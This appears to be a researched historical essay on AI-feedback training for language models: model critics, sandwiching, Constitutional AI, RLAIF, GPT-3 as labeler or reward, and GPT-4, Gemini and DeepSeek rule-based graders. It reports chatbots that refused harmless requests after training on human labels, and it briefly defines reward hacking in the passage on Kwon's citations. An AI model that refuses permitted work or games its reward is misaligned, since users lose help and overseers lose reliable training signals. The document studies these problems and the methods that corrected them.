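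People may accept whatever a machine suggests, so the team tested whether its help led labelers to real flaws. Some labelers wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other labelers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of their criticisms valid in both cases, at 73% and 71%.

Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their own summaries in response to critiques, which is very close to the first stage of Constitutional AI. Revision improved large models' summaries but did little or nothing for small models'. The team believed that models had "only recently reached a scale" at which they could criticize realistic work. Oversight proposals were years ahead of the models, but the experiments began when models became good enough, much as the strong-models view would predict.

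Bowman's team at Anthropic wanted a way to measure whether such help works. They ran a "sandwiching" experiment, an idea from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the model knows more than the people using it but less than an expert. The people try to get reliable answers from the model, and the researchers check those answers against expert knowledge. Participants answered specialized exam questions, or questions about a long story they had five minutes to read, with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. People with the chatbot scored about ten percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did by themselves. The experiment had only ten participants, and the researchers left out the best performer on each task because that person did better than the model even without help.

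This line of work reached production. In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code so that the company's human trainers could grade that code more accurately. The paper on it, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reported that on naturally occurring errors people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone. Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper and on Saunders's critiques, and Nat McAleese, from the Sparrow team, were co-authors.

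More recent evidence from scientific peer review shows that model-written comments can change how people grade. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomized experiment at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, that offered model feedback on 20,000 peer reviews. It found that 27% of the reviewers updated their reviews, which grew by 80 words. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers* (2026) also cites a randomized deployment in which AI feedback made people's reviews more specific and easier to act on. These reviewers were judging papers rather than training data. Research on debate has also continued. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman traces a later plan for debates between AIs, with a human moderator, back to Irving's 2018 paper.

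The cost argument explains critics less well than it explains AI preference labels. A company that wants cheap labels will try to replace human labelers, whereas using a critic means adding a model to help them. Saunders's labelers took slightly longer with this help because they had more flaws to write down. A software company might still pay for a critic to get more accurate labels on difficult code. But oversight researchers built and tested critics in 2022, when models were only just good enough, and the price of labels gave others little reason to do the same.

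### How Constitutional AI works

Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, the model rewrites its own bad answers. Bai and colleagues started with a chatbot trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. If someone asks it how to get into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify how its answer is harmful, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against the hack.

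Each critique and revision follows a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Most of these cover harmful, unethical or illegal content in slightly different words. Others concern whether an answer is suitable for children, or resembles what a sensitive friend or therapist would say. The model did four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, producing about 731,000 revised answers. The team then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

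The second stage is RLAIF. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one with no chatbot training, receives the conversation, both answers labeled (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them, drawn from a second list of 16. One asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The text ends just before the choice, and the researchers read off the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next thing to write:

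label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the feedback model gives (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) 0.2, the label is 0.75. Training then pushes the preference model to give A a 75% chance of winning, which means scoring it about 1.1 points above B. The label preserves the feedback model's uncertainty, and rounding the labels to 0 or 1 made the results much worse.

The researchers also tried having a helpful chatbot reason step by step before it chose. This made its choices more accurate but pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100%, because once it had reasoned its way to an answer, it was almost certain to pick that answer. A label of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the two responses' scores, and chatbots trained on such labels gave extreme answers. The researchers first limited the labels to between 20% and 80%, which helped a little, and then to between 40% and 60%. The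 highest possible label was then 60%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.4 points.

The preference model learned from 182,831 of the AI comparisons, all about harmlessness, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons, all about helpfulness. AI labels thus made up 57% of the total. People still supplied a good deal:

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to draw out harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
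| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |

People had also supplied the preferences behind the helpful chatbot that the whole process started from.

### What the tests found

Before training on AI feedback, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could judge answers. They used 438 pairs of answers, each labeled by researchers to show which was more helpful, honest or harmless. About half came from an earlier project, but models now got well over 90% of those right, so the team wrote 217 harder pairs. They gave language models the pairs as multiple-choice questions and compared the results with those of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The largest language model, with 52 billion parameters, came close to the preference models when it reasoned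 step by step, and averaging five attempts helped slightly more. From the trend across model sizes, the team predicted that even larger language models would be competitive with the preference models.

Crowd workers then talked to the finished chatbots and chose between pairs of replies, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The team converted these into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The chatbots trained with AI feedback scored significantly higher on harmlessness than those trained on human labels, and were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Step-by-step reasoning made them slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The chatbot trained with only the first stage was more harmful than the one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

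The comparison was somewhat unfair to human feedback. In Anthropic's earlier project, crowd workers had chosen whichever answer was more harmless, so they often rewarded flat refusals, and the chatbot trained on their labels learned to refuse. For the new tests, the team told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection when two were equally harmless. Workers therefore marked the human-trained chatbot down for flat refusals, which its training had rewarded. The result shows that model judgments under new instructions beat human judgments under old ones, but not that models judge harm better than people with the same instructions would have.

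Too much training on AI feedback could make the chatbot harsh with users who asked about harmful subjects, or make it add the same reassurance to most of its answers.

### Evidence for both sides in one paper

The strongest evidence for the oversight view is that Anthropic used AI feedback before it had to. Its feedback model had 52 billion parameters and trailed the human-trained preference models a little on the 438 questions. The company also already had human labels for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they could have mixed these with the AI labels, but explain that they left them out because they wanted to "reduce human input to an extreme" and show that the technique still worked. A team that cared only about the product would probably have used every label it had.

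The paper lists four motives. The first is supervising future AI, and the last is avoiding new rounds of labeling. The second and third are getting rid of evasive answers and making the chatbot's goals readable, by setting them out in a list of principles rather than in tens of thousands of private labels that nobody can make sense of.

Anthropic had a practical reason to replace the human labels it had already paid for, because it had learned that they rewarded the wrong behavior. It could pay people to redo them under better instructions, or rewrite a few sentences and have a model produce 182,831 new ones. The commercial value of avoiding new human labels weakens the argument that only a researcher would have left them out. Any company with a chatbot that refused too much would have faced the same choice.

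The predicted trend also supports the strong-models view. If larger models would soon match human-trained preference models without special training, anyone with a larger model would have found this out.

Some of the paper's experiments suggest that its most distinctive parts mattered least. When the team skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. The critiques themselves were often inaccurate or overstated. Using more principles did not noticeably improve the revisions' harmlessness scores, although the researchers found that varied principles made the preference model more robust. In a large model, then, the self-critique inherited from oversight research was nearly optional. The biggest gain came from asking a model to choose between two responses and training on its answer, and a cost-conscious engineer would be most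 likely to think of that step.

### Whether the first team was a necessary one

To show that oversight research was needed as well as first, its defenders have to show that Anthropic's lead came from its oversight motive and that teams without that motive would have been slow to follow.

The lead may have come partly from resources. In 2022, anyone who wanted to try RLAIF on a chatbot needed a large language model, working reinforcement learning software, a chatbot that already followed instructions, and a stock of difficult prompts. Anthropic had all of these, but most university groups did not, and could have had the idea without being able to test it. But Anthropic had built much of this for its alignment research, so it is hard to count these resources as a cause separate from that research.

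DeepMind also had what it needed to train on AI feedback. Sparrow was built on a 70-billion-parameter model, larger than Anthropic's, and Glaese's team had a set of written rules and a model that applied them to conversations. The team could have asked the underlying model whether Sparrow had broken a rule and trained on its answer, but they paid people to decide. This may mean the step was less obvious than it looks now, since the team was one change away and didn't take it. They may also have had good reason to doubt the model's judgment, or may just not have got around to trying. Their paper appeared only three months before Anthropic's.

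However one reads it, Sparrow suggests that Constitutional AI was not far ahead of other research. In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues describe several earlier methods of self-critique and natural-language feedback, including Saunders's, as "very similar" to their own first stage. OpenAI already had models revising their work in response to critiques, and DeepMind had models applying written rules. Even if Anthropic had never run the project, someone at one of those companies would very likely have combined the two approaches within a year or so.

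But these teams were also doing oversight research, and they knew one another's work. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, worked on both Perez's red teaming and Sparrow. Perez had joined Anthropic by the time of Constitutional AI and is one of its authors. Bai and colleagues thank Christiano for discussions and Maja Trebacz, one of Sparrow's lead authors, for comments on a draft. Without any oversight research, most of the teams that would have caught up quickly would be gone too. So even if the single paper was replaceable, the field as a whole could have had a much larger effect.

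The size of that effect probably differs between the parts of the method. The case for oversight research is strongest for critics that help human graders, because that work answered a question about supervision that does not come up when the aim is only cheap labels. It is also fairly strong for training a chatbot on a readable list of principles, though a company could have made such a list from the written instructions it gave its labelers. It is weakest for the plain AI preference label. Since 2017, a model could have replaced the human judge in RLHF, and the 2018 proposals added nothing that the swap required. Oversight researchers contributed a willingness to try the swap early, and how much time that saved depends on what people outside their group were already doing with model judgments in 2022.

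## Who else had models grading training data before GPT-4

If strong models were enough to produce AI feedback, people with no interest in oversight should have started training on model judgments soon after GPT-3 went on sale, and some should have been close to RLAIF by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If AI feedback depended on oversight research, the same people should have started only after reading Constitutional AI, if at all.

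By August 2021, a Microsoft team was training models on labels from GPT-3. By the end of September 2022, more than two months before Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a Stanford group had submitted a paper in which GPT-3 supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. But the Stanford group was training small game-playing programs, and most outside groups that trained language models selected their data using known answers, a vote or a few simple rules. Whether any of these groups would have reached AI feedback depends on how hard the remaining steps were.

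### Labels and filters from GPT-3

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, 16 months before Constitutional AI, that GPT-3 could label training data more cheaply than people. They showed GPT-3 a few labeled examples, such as movie reviews marked positive or negative, then a new review, and took the next word it wrote as the label. They used these labels to train smaller models that were cheaper to run. A label for a movie review cost as little as 0.2 cents from GPT-3, compared with 11 cents from a person. A small model trained on $1.10 worth of GPT-3's labels did as well as one trained on $27.50 worth of human labels, a saving of 96%. Across nine tasks, which also included summarizing news and writing questions, the savings ranged from 50% to 96%.

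These savings applied to small budgets. With large budgets, human labels still produced the better model. The team also tried paying people to redo only the GPT-3 labels with the lowest confidence. On a task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they needed, this raised the small model's accuracy from 77% to 80% for the same $2.20.

The Microsoft team wanted cheaper labels and cited no alignment research. But they warned that GPT-3 was not yet reliable enough for "high-stakes" labels, such as identifying toxic language, and pointed to OpenAI's safety advice. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic had a model judge harmful text. A team that only wants to save money can start by having models label movie reviews and leave the sensitive judgments to people for years.

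Two months after the Microsoft paper, a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had a model choose which training examples to keep. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write about 6.5 million statements of everyday cause and effect, such as that someone who starts running gets in shape. This cost about $6,000, while they estimated that a human-written collection a tenth of the size had cost about $40,000. People accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's statements and 86.8% of the human-written ones.

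To close the gap, the group collected 10,000 human judgments of GPT-3's statements and trained a small language model, called a critic, to predict them. They kept only the 2.5 million statements that the critic rated highest, and people accepted 96.4% of these. A model trained on this filtered set made acceptable inferences 87.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the same model trained on the human-written collection and 73.3% for GPT-3 itself.

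The critic learned from human judgments, as a preference model does, so it isn't AI feedback in the strict sense. West and colleagues also tried filtering statements by the probability GPT-3 assigned to them, which required no human judgments, but the trained critic was better at telling good statements from bad. Probability is a crude test of GPT-3's judgment because it measures how predictable a sentence is rather than whether it is true. Still, the result gave the group little reason to try having GPT-3 grade the statements directly.

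### Models that trained on their own answers

In 2022, several teams had language models write their own training examples, and each team needed a way to throw out the bad ones.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Google, March 2022) used known answers to select a model's training data. The researchers had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning before answering each question. If the answer was correct, they kept the reasoning. If not, they gave the model the right answer and asked it to reason backward from there. They trained the original model on everything they had kept, then repeated the process with the improved version. It reached 72.5% on multiple-choice common-sense questions, about the same as a model 30 times its size.

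No model judges anything in this method, but Zelikman's team noticed that their filter amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the model answers a question *x* with reasoning *r* and answer *ŷ*, and the known answer is *y*. On average, training pushes the model in the direction

𝟙(*ŷ* = *y*) × ∇ log *p*(*r*, *ŷ* | *x*)

The right-hand factor is the adjustment that would make the model more likely to write the same thing again. The left-hand factor is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the model learns only from correct answers. Replacing the answer key with another model's judgment would make this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Zelikman and colleagues didn't need to do that, because their questions came with answers.

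In October 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues at Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on its own reasoning without an answer key. As described in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, they had PaLM answer each question 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and kept the reasoning that led to it. One question was what a family pays for a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees with a 20% tip. In the paper's illustration, two attempts arrive at $108 and one leaves out the appetizer and gets $96, so the team would keep the reasoning behind the first two. Training on such examples raised PaLM's score on a set of school math problems from 74.4% to 82.1%.

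This comes closer to AI feedback because the model's own output determines what it learns from, but no model grades the answers. A vote works for restaurant bills, where correct answers match, but not for advice or conversation, where two good replies rarely use the same words. PaLM was ten times the size of the model that supplied the judgments for Constitutional AI, so Huang and colleagues could have used it to grade answers directly. The Sparrow team at DeepMind was also close to AI feedback and had a large enough model to try it.

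In December 2022, the same month as Constitutional AI, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 write the tasks as well as the answers, expanding 175 handwritten tasks to more than 52,000. Training on this material raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with an early version of InstructGPT at 40.8. *Unnatural Instructions*, published the same month by researchers at Tel Aviv University and Meta, produced 64,000 examples by showing an OpenAI model three sample tasks and having it write a fourth.

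*Self-Instruct* used simple rules to filter out tasks that were too short, too long, about images, or too similar to earlier ones. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand, only 54% were valid in every respect. GPT-3 was already judging whether each task was a classification task, so the team could easily have prompted it to judge whether each answer was right. They may have doubted that GPT-3 could do this well, since it scored only 6.8 at following instructions itself.

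People who talked to Meta's chatbots only sometimes said when a reply was bad. In Meta research published in October 2022, Shi and colleagues trained a classifier on the replies that people had marked as good or bad and used it to label the rest. They trained another model to turn bad replies into good ones, then trained the chatbot on the corrected versions. This resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI, except that Meta's models learned what counted as bad from the chatbot's users rather than from written principles.

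### GPT-3 as a reward function

The closest forerunner of RLAIF was *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), although it did not train a language model. Like the 2017 team behind RLHF, the researchers were interested in goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as "be a versatile negotiator". They let people state the goal in words and used GPT-3 to judge whether a program had met it.

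"Reward Design with Language Models" uses GPT-3 to grade a program as it learns a task. The prompt describes the task, gives the user's goal as a description or a few examples, recounts what the program did, and asks whether that behavior meets the goal. A short script turns GPT-3's "Yes" into a reward of 1 and its "No" into 0, and the program adjusts to the reward and tries again.

The team tested this on three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The program had to respond to offers as a particular person would, for example by rejecting anything under 30% of the total. Given ten examples of that person's choices, GPT-3 and a small network trained on them judged the program's decisions about equally well. Given one example with a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate, but the network, which couldn't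 use the explanation, did not. With the example alone, GPT-3's accuracy also fell, by about 32%.

The researchers gave GPT-3 no examples of the goal for a group of simple two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They only named a principle, such as total welfare, equality or Rawlsian fairness, which favors the outcome that is best for whoever gets least. Programs trained on GPT-3's judgments always picked a suitable outcome for total welfare and equality. They did so 75% of the time for Rawlsian fairness, which GPT-3 had defined partly incorrectly.

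The last task was a negotiation over books, hats and balls that could run to 100 steps. From three examples, GPT-3 had to tell whether the program was negotiating in a given style, such as stubborn or competitive. The researchers then measured how often the trained programs behaved as intended:

| Task | Baseline | GPT-3 as reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 90% | 100% |
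| Two-player games | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 33% | 80% | 84% |

Programs rewarded by GPT-3 beat the baselines by an average of 35 percentage points. In the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation, the baseline was a program trained on the small network's judgments. In the two-player games, it was a program trained on GPT-3's judgments when GPT-3 had not been told the goal. In the negotiation, GPT-3's judgments were almost as useful as the true reward, a formula the researchers wrote to check the results. In a small trial, ten people each chose a negotiating style. They rated programs trained for that style 3.7 out of 5 and programs trained for the opposite style 1.6.

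Some of these results support the view that everyone was waiting for better models. When Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, the labels were 15% less accurate and the trained programs 49% less accurate. GPT-2 still labeled better than the small network, but the programs trained with its labels were slightly worse than those trained with the network's. The method gave a large benefit with a 2022 model but none with a 2019 model.

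*Reward Design with Language Models* appeared online at the end of February 2023, after Constitutional AI, but the work was older. It was a paper at ICLR 2023, which required abstracts by September 21, 2022 and full papers by September 28. Reviewers' comments came out on November 5, more than a month before Constitutional AI. ICLR had warned that it would remove placeholder abstracts, so the team must have had the central idea by September, though they could have changed details and wording later.

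Their list of contributions begins, "We introduce the idea of using LLMs as a proxy reward function." *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, a 2022 ICML paper, had already used a different kind of model, CLIP, which matches images with text, to produce rewards from a written description of the goal and raw images of the scene. It addressed the same problem, that rewards take a lot of work to design. People working on games and robots therefore had their own reasons to use general-purpose models as judges, and at least two groups had done so before Anthropic published anything about RLAIF.

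### Which of them had the same idea

The table sets the main forerunners beside Constitutional AI.

| Date | Team | What the model did | Reinforcement learning on a language model? | Stated motive | Alignment work cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Wang and colleagues (Microsoft) | Wrote labels, summaries and questions | No | Cheaper labels | None |
| October 2021 | West and colleagues (University of Washington, Allen Institute) | Wrote examples; a critic trained on human verdicts filtered them | No | Human-written knowledge is expensive | None |
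| March 2022 | Zelikman and colleagues (Stanford, Google) | Wrote reasoning; an answer key filtered it | No, but the training approximates it | Human-written reasoning is expensive | None in its review of earlier work on feedback or reasoning |
| By September 2022 | Kwon and colleagues (Stanford, DeepMind) | Scored behavior | No, on small networks | An easier way to state goals | RLHF and reward hacking |
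| October 2022 | Huang and colleagues (University of Illinois, Google) | Wrote answers; a majority vote filtered them | No | Less human supervision | InstructGPT, as an example of costly data |
| December 2022 | Wang and colleagues (*Self-Instruct*) | Wrote tasks and answers; simple rules filtered them | No | Human-written tasks are costly and too alike | InstructGPT, as a benchmark |
| December 2022 | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | Wrote revisions and compared answers | Yes | Supervising future AI; fewer human labels | Debate, amplification, critiques |

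Anthropic's version of RLAIF has three features. A model judges outputs by following instructions, without first learning from thousands of human judgments. The model's judgments supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The system being trained is also a language model. None of the six earlier or simultaneous projects has all three features.

Kwon and colleagues used a language model as the reward, and the only missing step was using that reward to train a language model. Their description of the work makes that step look small. They explain that RLHF fine-tunes a language model on large amounts of user data before using it as the reward, while they use one without the fine-tuning. Their framework works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and applied to a chatbot it would be direct-RLAIF, which Google tested the following year. They also planned to replace GPT-3's yes-or-no answers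 with the probabilities it gives to each word, which is how Anthropic's team made its preference labels. The two groups seem to have worked on the same design separately, so it is reasonable to count this as the same invention in a different setting, at least for scoring outputs directly.

A chatbot is harder to train with an AI judge, though. In the Ultimatum Game the program can only accept or reject, and in the negotiation it has five kinds of move and doesn't write sentences, so it has little room to learn odd behavior that GPT-3 happens to reward. A chatbot can write anything, and Anthropic's team had to deal with overconfident labels, harsh replies and repeated reassurances before the method worked well. The Stanford group also had a limited budget for GPT-3. For the two simpler tasks, they collected its answers in advance and reused them, which isn't possible when a chatbot keeps producing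 new text.

Wang's team at Microsoft also trained models on model judgments, so their work is AI feedback in the broad sense used here. But GPT-3 was labeling existing text, not evaluating another model's behavior. The other four projects are related to AI feedback but aren't examples of it. They show that from 2021 onward, people outside oversight research were using models to write training data and using automatic methods to filter it, mainly because human data was expensive. Models would have taken over both jobs without Constitutional AI, and probably without any oversight research.

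None of these teams asked a model to compare two outputs and then trained on its choice, which is the step that gave RLAIF its name. Somebody could have done this without publishing it, especially since companies had little reason to write papers about how they saved money on labeling. But researchers who wanted cheap data in 2022 could discard the bad examples and train a model to imitate the rest, which was easier than building a preference model.

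### Whether borrowed ideas spoil the comparison

How independent these projects look depends on which of the three counterfactual worlds one has in mind.

All six would almost certainly exist if Constitutional AI alone were missing. Five were finished or well under way before Anthropic's paper came out, and *Self-Instruct* appeared the same month. Kwon's team doesn't cite Anthropic's paper, even in the version of their own paper posted in February 2023.

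Most of these projects would also exist without oversight research. The projects by Wang's team at Microsoft and by West's group are the clearest cases, since neither cites any alignment research. Kwon and colleagues cite a good deal of it, including the 2017 paper on RLHF, InstructGPT, Anthropic's earlier RLHF paper, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei and Christiano wrote with others. *Concrete Problems* contains an early statement of the oversight problem, but Kwon's team cites it for reward hacking, in which a program finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They don't cite debate, amplification or model-written critiques, or thank any of the oversight researchers behind those ideas. They wanted to make it easier for ordinary users to tell a program what to do, and people could have judged the program's behavior for themselves.

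It is much less certain that Kwon's work would have succeeded without any alignment research. The rewards came from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that *Self-Instruct* lists among the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI's alignment team helped create. The Stanford group could have used the original GPT-3 instead, and the method might have worked to some extent, since even GPT-2 labeled better than the small network. But nobody knows how much of the 35-point gain came from GPT-3's size and how much from its training to follow instructions.

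This test can be applied too strictly. The team that built the original GPT-3 included Amodei and several others who later founded Anthropic, so a strict enough standard would disqualify everyone who used the model, including the Microsoft team that only wanted cheaper labels for movie reviews. The result would then depend on who built large language models rather than who thought of AI feedback.

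Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of influence than shared tools. The subtitle of *Self-Instruct* includes the word "aligning", and Kwon's team describes its programs as "objective-aligned", but by 2022 researchers used "aligned" for almost any model that did what its user asked, whether or not they worried about machines that people couldn't supervise. A better test is whether a method would work without the research it cites, and by that test Huang's method and *Self-Instruct* owe little to alignment research. Huang's team mentions InstructGPT only as an example of how much effort human data takes, and the team's voting method would be the same without it. *Self-Instruct* uses InstructGPT as the model to beat, but it trains the original GPT-3 and could have compared the result with instruction-following models from other groups.

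Kwon's team owed more to RLHF, which had already shown that a fine-tuned language model can supply rewards. That made it easier to think of getting rewards by prompting a model instead. The CLIP paper suggests that researchers could also have reached the idea through robotics, without working on chatbots, but it doesn't show how long they would have taken to bring it back to language models. The group that had the idea in September 2022 was training programs to divide up hats and balls, while the groups at Google and Meta that had their own large models were still relying on votes and users' complaints.

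## How AI feedback entered production models

While outside researchers were using GPT-3, OpenAI already had a much better grader in GPT-4. It began preparing the model for release in early August 2022, four months before Anthropic published Constitutional AI. By the time GPT-4 went on sale in March 2023, OpenAI had used the model's own judgments to train it. Google, DeepSeek and other large developers have since used some form of AI feedback to train their models. If they took the idea from oversight research, that research changed the chatbots people use. Constitutional AI may have come first without making much difference if they worked the idea out themselves.

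### GPT-4 as its own grader

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that after RLHF, the model still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, but also refused to answer innocent questions, such as where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI thought such faults could arise when its instructions to human labelers were too vague.

To correct them, OpenAI wrote rubrics and had GPT-4 apply them. The grader, which OpenAI called a rule-based reward model, received the chatbot's answer, a rubric and sometimes the user's prompt. The rubric was a multiple-choice question. The one for refusals had 18 options, and the first described an answer that briefly apologizes and says the chatbot can't help. Others covered refusals that lecture the user, refusals that change the subject, and several kinds of harmful content. A separate rubric for medical and legal advice checked whether the answer admitted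 a lack of qualifications, used tentative wording and recommended seeing a professional.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a reward based on the grader's choice to the usual score from the preference model. The chatbot earned this extra reward by refusing harmful requests in the right style and by not refusing prompts known to be safe. OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that looked almost the same, so that the chatbot would learn to tell the two apart.

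The grader worked from the rubric, with no special training for the task. DeepMind's Sparrow team had used a similar method six months earlier, but had trained its rule model on human ratings.

OpenAI also used GPT-4's judgments to stop the chatbot from inventing details when it was supposed to rely only on a text it had been given. GPT-4 answered a prompt, then listed everything in its answer that it had made up. If it found anything, it rewrote the answer without those details and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times. When a version passed, OpenAI paired it with the original answer and added the pair to the preference model's training data, with the corrected answer marked as better.

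This second procedure is RLAIF because a model's judgments replaced human comparisons in training the preference model. It uses the same critique and revision steps as the first stage of Constitutional AI, but Anthropic trained its chatbot to imitate the revisions, while OpenAI used them to create comparison data.

GPT-4 responded to requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. That figure reflects the combined effect of all of OpenAI's safety measures and the change to a stronger model, so it doesn't measure how much the AI grading contributed.

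### Whom OpenAI credited

In the main part of the report, OpenAI describes the rule-based graders as related to two DeepMind papers, one on Sparrow and one by Perez's team on automated red teaming. That part cites Anthropic's earlier paper on RLHF but not Constitutional AI. The system card, a safety document attached to the report, cites Constitutional AI alongside Sparrow where it introduces the graders. The card cites Constitutional AI twice more, once in a passage about building content filters and once in a chart caption, where OpenAI apparently meant to cite a different Anthropic paper. OpenAI credits nobody for the procedure that corrected invented details.

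OpenAI knew about Constitutional AI by March 2023, but the citation doesn't show that it got the idea from that paper. OpenAI had been working with GPT-4 since August 2022. The Sparrow paper came out that September and Constitutional AI in December, and OpenAI could have added the graders before, between or after the two. The three months from December to March would have been enough time, because a grader that needs only a rubric doesn't require a large new set of human labels.

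The evidence is better that OpenAI drew on oversight research in general. It called its whole approach a "model-assisted safety pipeline" and cited its own 2022 statement on alignment research, written by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Leike, who had long worked on RLHF and model-written critiques, was also one of GPT-4's two alignment leads. The relevant part of GPT-4 was therefore led by people who had been thinking about AI-assisted supervision for years.

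However, the credits also list ten people who built the infrastructure for "model-graded evaluation", meaning tests in which a model marks the answers. A company would want that whether or not it cared about oversight. Five of the ten are also listed under model safety, including Chong Zhang, who co-led the work on refusals. Another, Shixiang Shane Gu, had co-written the Google paper in which PaLM learned from a majority vote among its own answers. OpenAI therefore had staff from both lines of research, and some were building graders for tests while working on the model's safety. They could easily have moved from using graders in tests to using them in training without reading Anthropic's paper.

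### Google and DeepSeek

Google more openly acknowledged the influence of Constitutional AI. When it trained its first Gemini models, released in December 2023, it listed about 20 types of harm and collected prompts likely to provoke each one. To produce good answers, it combined human work with a procedure that it described as "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI. Google inserted passages from its content policies into a model's prompt as "constitutions", and the model used them to revise answers and choose between candidate answers. Google also used these passages to encourage the model not to take sides on disputed subjects such as elections. It then trained Gemini to imitate the resulting answers.

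Google used a model for rewriting and filtering, but it described Gemini's preference data as human ratings. It borrowed something like the first stage of Constitutional AI and, as far as it disclosed, did not use RLAIF. This fits the expectation that filters are the easiest form of AI feedback to adopt.

Google was using the word "constitution" before Gemini came out. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) presented a Google tool for people designing their own chatbots. The designer sees three possible replies and can praise, criticize or rewrite one of them. The tool turns that feedback into a principle and adds it to the chatbot's "Constitution", which becomes part of its prompt. The tool did not train the model, so it is better evidence that Google borrowed the vocabulary than that it borrowed the training method.

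The rules were Google's own. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists six kinds of content that the company's models should avoid, including hate speech, harassment and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, and describes these policies as part of Google's standard framework for generative AI. A company with millions of users needs a content policy even if it never gives that policy to a model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further with AI feedback in DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. For math and coding questions, it could often check answers automatically. For open-ended questions, it had the model vote on answers several times and used the result as feedback. DeepSeek called this "the constitutional AI approach" and cited Anthropic's paper. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0, or 89.6 when it voted six times.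 The best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7.

DeepSeek wanted better answers in general, whereas Anthropic had used AI feedback only for harmlessness. DeepSeek reported that its method significantly improved the model in subjective evaluations. But GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for the model's published scores on open-ended conversation, so those scores don't show how much of the improvement people would have noticed.

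DeepSeek's acknowledgment of Constitutional AI is the most explicit by any of these developers, but it may overstate the influence of Anthropic's paper. By late 2024, AI judges were widely used, and researchers had been taking votes among a model's own answers for at least two years. DeepSeek could have combined the two methods without the paper, under a different name.

### Rules in place of principles

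OpenAI published a fuller account of model-graded rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which began with a problem in the company's human labels. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped people in other countries. Correcting such a mistake usually meant collecting new labels.

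The team broke OpenAI's policy into simple statements that could be true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A grading model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. The answer's total reward was

*R*(total) = *R*(preference model) + Σ *w*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ

where *φ*ᵢ is mostly such a probability and *w*ᵢ is the weight attached to it. Suppose the preference model gives 2.0 to a refusal that scolds the user and 1.5 to a plain one, and scolding has a weight of −3. If the grader puts the chance of scolding at 90% for the first answer and 5% for the second, their totals are −0.7 and 1.35, and the plain refusal wins.

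To set the weights, the team had a model write answers with specified qualities, so the team knew the correct ranking in advance. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the model might write one ideal refusal, two refusals with particular faults, and one answer containing the prohibited material. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts. Sparrow had required people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations.

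The researchers measured the results with an F1 score, which is high only if a chatbot is both safe and useful. The chatbot trained with rules scored 97.1. The one trained with human safety labels scored 91.7, lower than the 95.8 for a chatbot trained only to be helpful, apparently because the human labels made it refuse too much.

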